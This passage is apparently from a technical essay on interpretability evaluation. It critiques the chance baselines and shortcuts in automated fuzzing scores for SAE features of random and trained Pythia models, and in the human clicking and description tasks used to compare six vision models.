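A random network might score high for either of two reasons. The test may be so easy that judges can pass it without a good explanation, in which case it needs repair. Or the features may be understandable because they reflect simple patterns in the text that random weights preserve. In that case the test works, but a high score is not evidence of learned computation.

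The control is evidence against the simplest version of the first reading. For the 16 control features that Heap and colleagues describe in detail, the average fuzzing score is 0.49. Their test is based on EleutherAI's software, whose marks can leak answers. The control's explanations are so vague, such as "articles, prepositions, common words, and punctuation marks", that they must have given the judge little help on nearly every item. If the judge had been relying on the marks instead, it would probably have scored above chance.

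Individual features suggest a subtler problem:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layer | Where the feature activates | Explanation | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 16 | "record" | The token "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 12 | "unted", as in "undaunted" | The token "ol", often a suffix | 0.025 | 0.926 |
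| Trained | 16 | Apparently house numbers in addresses | Numbers used as identifiers or reference values | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Control | 16 | No clear pattern | Function words, punctuation, the beginnings of clauses | 0.583 | 0.472 |

The "record" feature fits the second reading, since it is simple and its explanation is correct. The "unted" feature is equally simple, but its explanation scores 0.926 despite naming the wrong token. The judge may have accepted this explanation because it mentions suffixes. Or, if the judge saw several items at once, it may have detected that some had the same token marked. Features tied to a single token make this shortcut easy, so it could raise the scores of random networks in particular. The control's features don't repeat marked tokens in this way.

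The four-way comparison lacks scores for explanations swapped between a random network's features, and these would help. Showing the judge one item at a time would remove the repetition, and adding negatives with other suffixes marked would test whether the explanation identifies the right suffix. If the scores stayed high after these changes, the second reading would be correct for those features. Both readings are probably partly true.

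### Looking for what training adds

If a random network's features really are understandable, we need a measure of how they differ from learned ones. Heap and colleagues propose one based on how many different tokens a feature responds to. Let p(t) be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

The measure is 0 if the feature activates on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. It increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, and stayed lower in the randomised models.

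High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the control's features have high entropy but no recognisable pattern. High entropy combined with a high fuzzing score is more informative. Averaging over all features hides a difference between the randomised and trained versions of Pythia-6.9B. In the randomised versions, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse scores. The trained version also had features that responded to many tokens but still had accurate explanations, such as the one for house numbers.

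Entropy can also miss something that training produced. For example, a feature might activate on "may" only when the word means the month. Its entropy would be 0, but it depends on context that a random network is unlikely to use correctly. Researchers could look for such features by testing explanations on texts that all contain the same token, where the feature activates in some and not in others. They could also check whether the trained network's explanations do better than a rule that predicts a feature's activation from the current token alone.

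The right random baseline depends on the claim. A random network tests whether a score depends on what the language model learned, while random directions in a trained network test whether it depends on what the SAE learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that learned features consistently had higher automated scores than baselines that included random directions, especially in early layers.

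Another approach is to test how a feature affects the language model's output instead of when it activates. Paulo and colleagues built an SAE from 131,072 random directions and compared its features' effects with those of learned features. In later layers, the learned features' effects were easier to explain, while the random features' effects remained uninterpretable. A random direction can respond to "small" without the model using that direction, so this test can detect a difference that fuzzing misses. It is less useful in early layers, where even learned features had low scores.

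## Tests that offer no wrong options

Another way to stop participants from ruling out wrong options is to offer none. After their control with mid-ranked images, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image format with two new tasks. To measure what they call localizability, they have participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. To measure semanticity (called nameability in an earlier version of the paper), they have participants describe the feature in a sentence.

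### Clicking and describing

In both tasks, the participant first studies a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from the method introduced in *RISE* (2018), which hides random parts of a photograph many times and records the network's output each time. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains, the result is essentially an average:

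heatmap value at a pixel = average output over all the masks that leave the pixel visible

Here the output is the feature's activation, so a pixel gets a high value if the feature tends to be active when that pixel is visible.

To make features comparable across models, *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), the workshop paper that introduced the clicking task, started from one random photograph for each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, it took the three features that contributed most to the prediction of a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which gave 1,677 trials per model. The larger study used the same number of trials and left out features that activate on most inputs. Because one feature can be in the top three for several photographs, the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305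 for ViT-B.

Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal time. Of these responses, 4,470 were descriptions, which leaves about 8,900 clicks, or slightly less than one per trial. They chose to collect so few clicks per trial because a pilot had suggested that testing more features gives a more stable score for a model than testing each feature more often. The scores for individual features are therefore very noisy.

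For semanticity, they used about 300 features per model, spread evenly over the range of localizability scores. They scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the photographs, using CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. (CLIP is also one of the six models in the study.) From each of the nine photographs, they cut a small square around the heatmap's peak. If t is the unit vector for the description and c₁ to c₉ are the unit vectors for the crops, then

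plausibility = (t·c₁ + t·c₂ + … + t·c₉)/9

The other measure, agreement, compares different people's descriptions of the same feature with each other.

### The six models

Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which researchers train on broad data for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. All except the smaller ViT-S are about the same size. The table gives the median scores, with localizability out of 100.

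| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80.0 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on both measures, by 6 to 15 points on localizability. The comparison with ViT-S is less clear because its localizability is practically the same as DINOv3's and CLIP's.

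Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between these scores and performance on other tasks. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 (p = 0.33). With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant, so they could easily have missed a substantial trade-off between capability and interpretability.

The differences between individual models are also somewhat uncertain. The main study compared localizability scores using rank tests that treat the scores as independent, although each participant contributed about 39 clicks. The workshop paper used a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between photographs, and found no significant difference between DINOv3 (median 78.1) and DINOv2 (median 71.2). ViT-B's 15-point lead over DINOv2 is about twice as large as that gap and probably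 more reliable.

### What a random click scores

To score a click, Colin and colleagues make a RISE heatmap of the new photograph, smooth it, and look up the value at the clicked point. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than this one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. With slightly simplified algebra, the score is

score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

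score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call this a chance-anchored score.

Suppose a focal feature responds to a bird's beak, and only 10% of the pixels are above the mean, so m = 0.9. A click at p = 0.95 scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.75

Now suppose a diffuse feature responds to grass, and half of the pixels are above the mean, so m = 0.5. A click at p = 0.95 scores

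0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.95

At p = 0.8, the click on the grass still scores 0.80. The click near the beak scores only 0.44, even though it is in the top fifth of the heatmap.

*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the clicking task, gives the chance level as 50%. The pixels hit by random clicks have, on average, the heatmap's mean value, and a pixel with that value scores 0.5. But the average score of random clicks can differ from 0.5, because the score doesn't rise in proportion to the heatmap's values. The papers don't calculate this average, but we can derive it from the formula.

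If a participant clicks at random and no two pixels have the same value, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability m it is below m, and the score is then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. With probability 1 − m it is above m, and the average is 0.75. Therefore

expected score = 0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m

The published results are medians, so the table also gives the median score of random clicks, which is 0.25/m when m is at least 0.5.

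| Percentile of the mean (m) | Share of pixels above the mean | Average score of random clicks | Median score of random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Random clicking therefore scores 0.5 only if the mean is at the 50th percentile. The plain percentile p averages 0.5 under random clicking whatever the heatmap looks like. Colin and colleagues adjusted it so that 0.5 would mean average activation for both focal and diffuse features. The adjustment does this, but it also makes the chance level depend on the feature.

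The result changes if many pixels have the same value. If all the pixels below the mean are tied, a click on any of them scores 0.5, and the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25m, or 0.525 when m = 0.9. Smoothed RISE heatmaps are unlikely to be that flat. They may not be very focused either, since *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) argues that the randomness in RISE generally makes its heatmaps too diffuse. Colin and colleagues don't report where the mean falls, so the true chance levels could be close to 0.5 or well below it.

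This error probably doesn't explain ViT-B's lead. Colin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between how concentrated a model's heatmaps are and its localizability, so high-scoring models tend to have focal features. Focal features usually have a high m, which means a low chance level. With a baseline of 0.5 for both models, ViT-B's median is 36 points above chance and DINOv2's is 21 points above. If m were 0.7 for every ViT-B feature and 0.5 for every DINOv2 feature, ViT-B's median would be 50 points above chance and DINOv2's would still be 21, so correcting for random clicks would increase ViT-B's lead.

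The choice of heatmap matters more for the ranking. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from HSIC, which finds important regions by measuring statistical dependence. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second to fourth. The two rankings correlated at 0.71 (p = 0.11). Colin and colleagues conclude that the main pattern isn't specific to RISE. That seems right for ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP, but not for its lead over DINOv3.

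All six models scored lower with HSIC, by 6 to 14 points. Participants had studied RISE heatmaps before clicking, so they may have learned what RISE in particular highlights. But if HSIC produces more focal heatmaps, even random clicks would score lower. Reporting the random-click score for each model and method would help separate these explanations without requiring new participants.

### Clicking on the main object

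People who don't understand a feature will probably click on the most prominent object, or near the centre of the photograph, where that object often is, rather than at random.

Suppose a dog fills 40% of a photograph, and a feature responds to the whole dog, so that exactly the dog's pixels are above the mean. A participant who ignores the explanation and clicks anywhere on the dog has a mean and median score of 0.75, which is higher than the published medians for DINOv2 and SigLIP.

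If the feature responds only to the dog's head, and the head is half of the dog, then m = 0.8. Her clicks on the head average 0.75. If the rest of the dog ranks just above the background, her clicks there average 0.5 × 0.7/0.8 = 0.44, so her overall average is 0.59. Random clicks over the whole photograph would average 0.35, so she gains 0.24 by clicking on the dog, without knowing anything about the feature.

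The researchers chose the features that mattered most for classifying the photograph, which may make this shortcut more useful. ImageNet's labels usually name the main object, so these features are more likely than randomly chosen ones to be active on that object.

Participants read a warning that the features were "not necessarily about the main object". This may have helped, but a participant who doesn't understand the explanation still has to click somewhere, and the main object was already a useful clue in the test with partly covered photographs.

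Tests of heatmaps have had a similar problem for years. In the pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies on a named object. A rule that always pointed at the centre scored 69.5% on one set of photographs, while one established heatmap method scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other kind of object present, the centre rule scored 42.6%. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp found that pointing at the centre was surprisingly accurate on ImageNet, so they made the game harder. Colin and colleagues also took their photographs from ImageNet, but their paper and its appendices include no control with random clicks, central clicks or clicks on the main object.

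Such a control could change how the models compare as well as their scores. ViT-S and ViT-B learned to predict labels, so their features may lie on the main object more often than those of the foundation models. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models tend to have diffuse features that mix local content with the wider scene. If so, a participant who always clicked on the main object would score higher on the supervised models, and part of their lead would come from where their features are rather than from how well people understand them. This is a hypothesis that the published scores can't rule out.

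Participants could also copy a position from the explanation. If all nine heatmaps are bright in the middle, even someone who has no idea what the bright regions have in common could sensibly guess by clicking in the middle of the new photograph. This would be a shortcut if the feature responds to dog snouts, which photographers happen to put in the middle, but it would reflect correct understanding if the feature responds to position itself.

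### Describing the object instead of the feature

Colin and colleagues argue that plausibility needs no correction for chance, because CLIP scores every description in the same space. But they report a chance level of 0.19, the average similarity between a description and an image from different features. The models' medians, from 0.253 to 0.274, are all fairly close to that level.

If 0.19 is the right baseline for every model, subtracting it leaves the ranking unchanged but increases the relative differences. ViT-B's raw score is 8% higher than SigLIP's, but its gain over chance is 32% higher (0.083 compared with 0.063).

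However, using the same scoring method for every model doesn't guarantee the same baseline, just as using the same screen layout didn't in the two-image test, because the crops and descriptions differ between models. If most of one model's features respond to parts of animals, a description of one feature will often fit another feature's crops quite well, and the model's baseline will be high. The medians span only 0.021, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between baselines would matter. Shuffling the descriptions among each model's own features would give each model its own baseline.

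That baseline would still be easy to beat, since it would come mostly from descriptions of the wrong objects. A participant who recognises the object in the nine photographs and ignores the heatmaps will do much better. Colin and colleagues give an example in which the feature responds to a stingray's eyes:

| Description | Similarity to crops | Similarity to full photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "stingray" | 0.261 | 0.312 |
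| "stingray's bulging eyes" | 0.290 | 0.312 |

With crops, the specific description scores higher, which is why Colin and colleagues used them. But "stingray" alone achieves 71% of the specific description's gain over chance, and its score is slightly above the medians for DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP. This is one feature, and CLIP matches some objects more easily than others, so we can't conclude that typical participants only named the object. Still, a participant could score 0.26 without knowing which part of the object matters.

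The two descriptions score the same when full photographs are used. When Colin and colleagues rescored all the descriptions this way, the order of the models hardly changed, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 grew from 0.013 to 0.019. They present this as evidence that the results are robust. But scoring with full photographs may give little credit for anything more specific than an object's name, so the differences between models could also come mainly from how easily people can name the objects.

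They also tried three other crop sizes, which left the ranking unchanged. They then tried six other models in place of CLIP as the scorer. For individual descriptions, these models' scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.70 to 0.91. ViT-B always scored higher than the four foundation models, and SigLIP always came last. The order in between was less stable, and with BLIP as the scorer, CLIP fell from third place to fifth.

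These checks are good evidence that the supervised models' lead isn't specific to one scorer. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because all seven scorers learned to match images with texts, and any of them could give a high score to the name of the main object. Scoring the object's name alone would show how much the participants' descriptions add. If the names produced the same ranking of models, the ranking would be weak evidence about how well people understand the features.

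Measuring agreement between descriptions has a related problem. Three people who all write "stingray" agree perfectly, although none has mentioned the eyes. If one writes "stingray's bulging eyes" and another "the raised part of a flat fish's head", their agreement may be lower even though both have noticed something more specific. A control group that saw the nine photographs without the heatmaps would show how much agreement comes from recognising the object.

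Localizability and plausibility correlate at 0.84 across the six models (p = 0.036). Colin and colleagues argue that two such different tasks are unlikely to agree by coincidence and must be measuring a stable property of the models' representations. Even if they are right, that property could be how often a model's features coincide with the main object. A participant who recognises the object can both click on it and name it, so the same shortcut could raise both scores.

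### Wrong answers that participants never see

Removing the distractors from the screen solves the problem that Colin and colleagues set out to solve. A participant can't identify a beak by ruling out corn, and she has no second photograph to compare with the first. But she can still give an answer that would be right for many features. Researchers could detect this by scoring her answer against wrong options that she never sees.

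Research on where people look in pictures offers a precedent. People tend to look near the centre, so a prediction that favours the centre of every picture can score highly. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a corrected score that takes its negative examples from places where people looked in other pictures. Those places are mostly central too, so favouring the centre no longer helps.

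We could do something similar with the clicks that Colin and colleagues collected. Scoring each click at the same position in a different photograph would measure the advantage of clicking near the centre. Scoring it in the same photograph, but against a different feature's heatmap, would also include the advantage of clicking on the main object. With three features from each of six models, a photograph has up to 18 clicks. The baseline for each feature would be the average score, on that feature's heatmap, of the clicks people made while looking for the other features.

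This baseline would sometimes be too strict. Two features might both respond to the dog's head, and participants who understood them perfectly would then click in the same place. A gain over the baseline would be good evidence that people had learned something specific to the feature, but they might have learned something even without a gain. Asking a separate group to click on the same photographs without any explanation would avoid this ambiguity.

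For descriptions, researchers could calculate how often a description fits its own feature's crops better than those of another feature that responds to the same kind of object. If one feature responds to a stingray's eyes and another to its fins, "stingray" should fit its own feature's crops better about half the time, and "stingray's bulging eyes" should do so most of the time. McCann's proposal to take negative texts from neighbouring features applies the same idea to language models. The scorer would have to distinguish such details, which made a difference of only 0.029 with CLIP in the stingray example.
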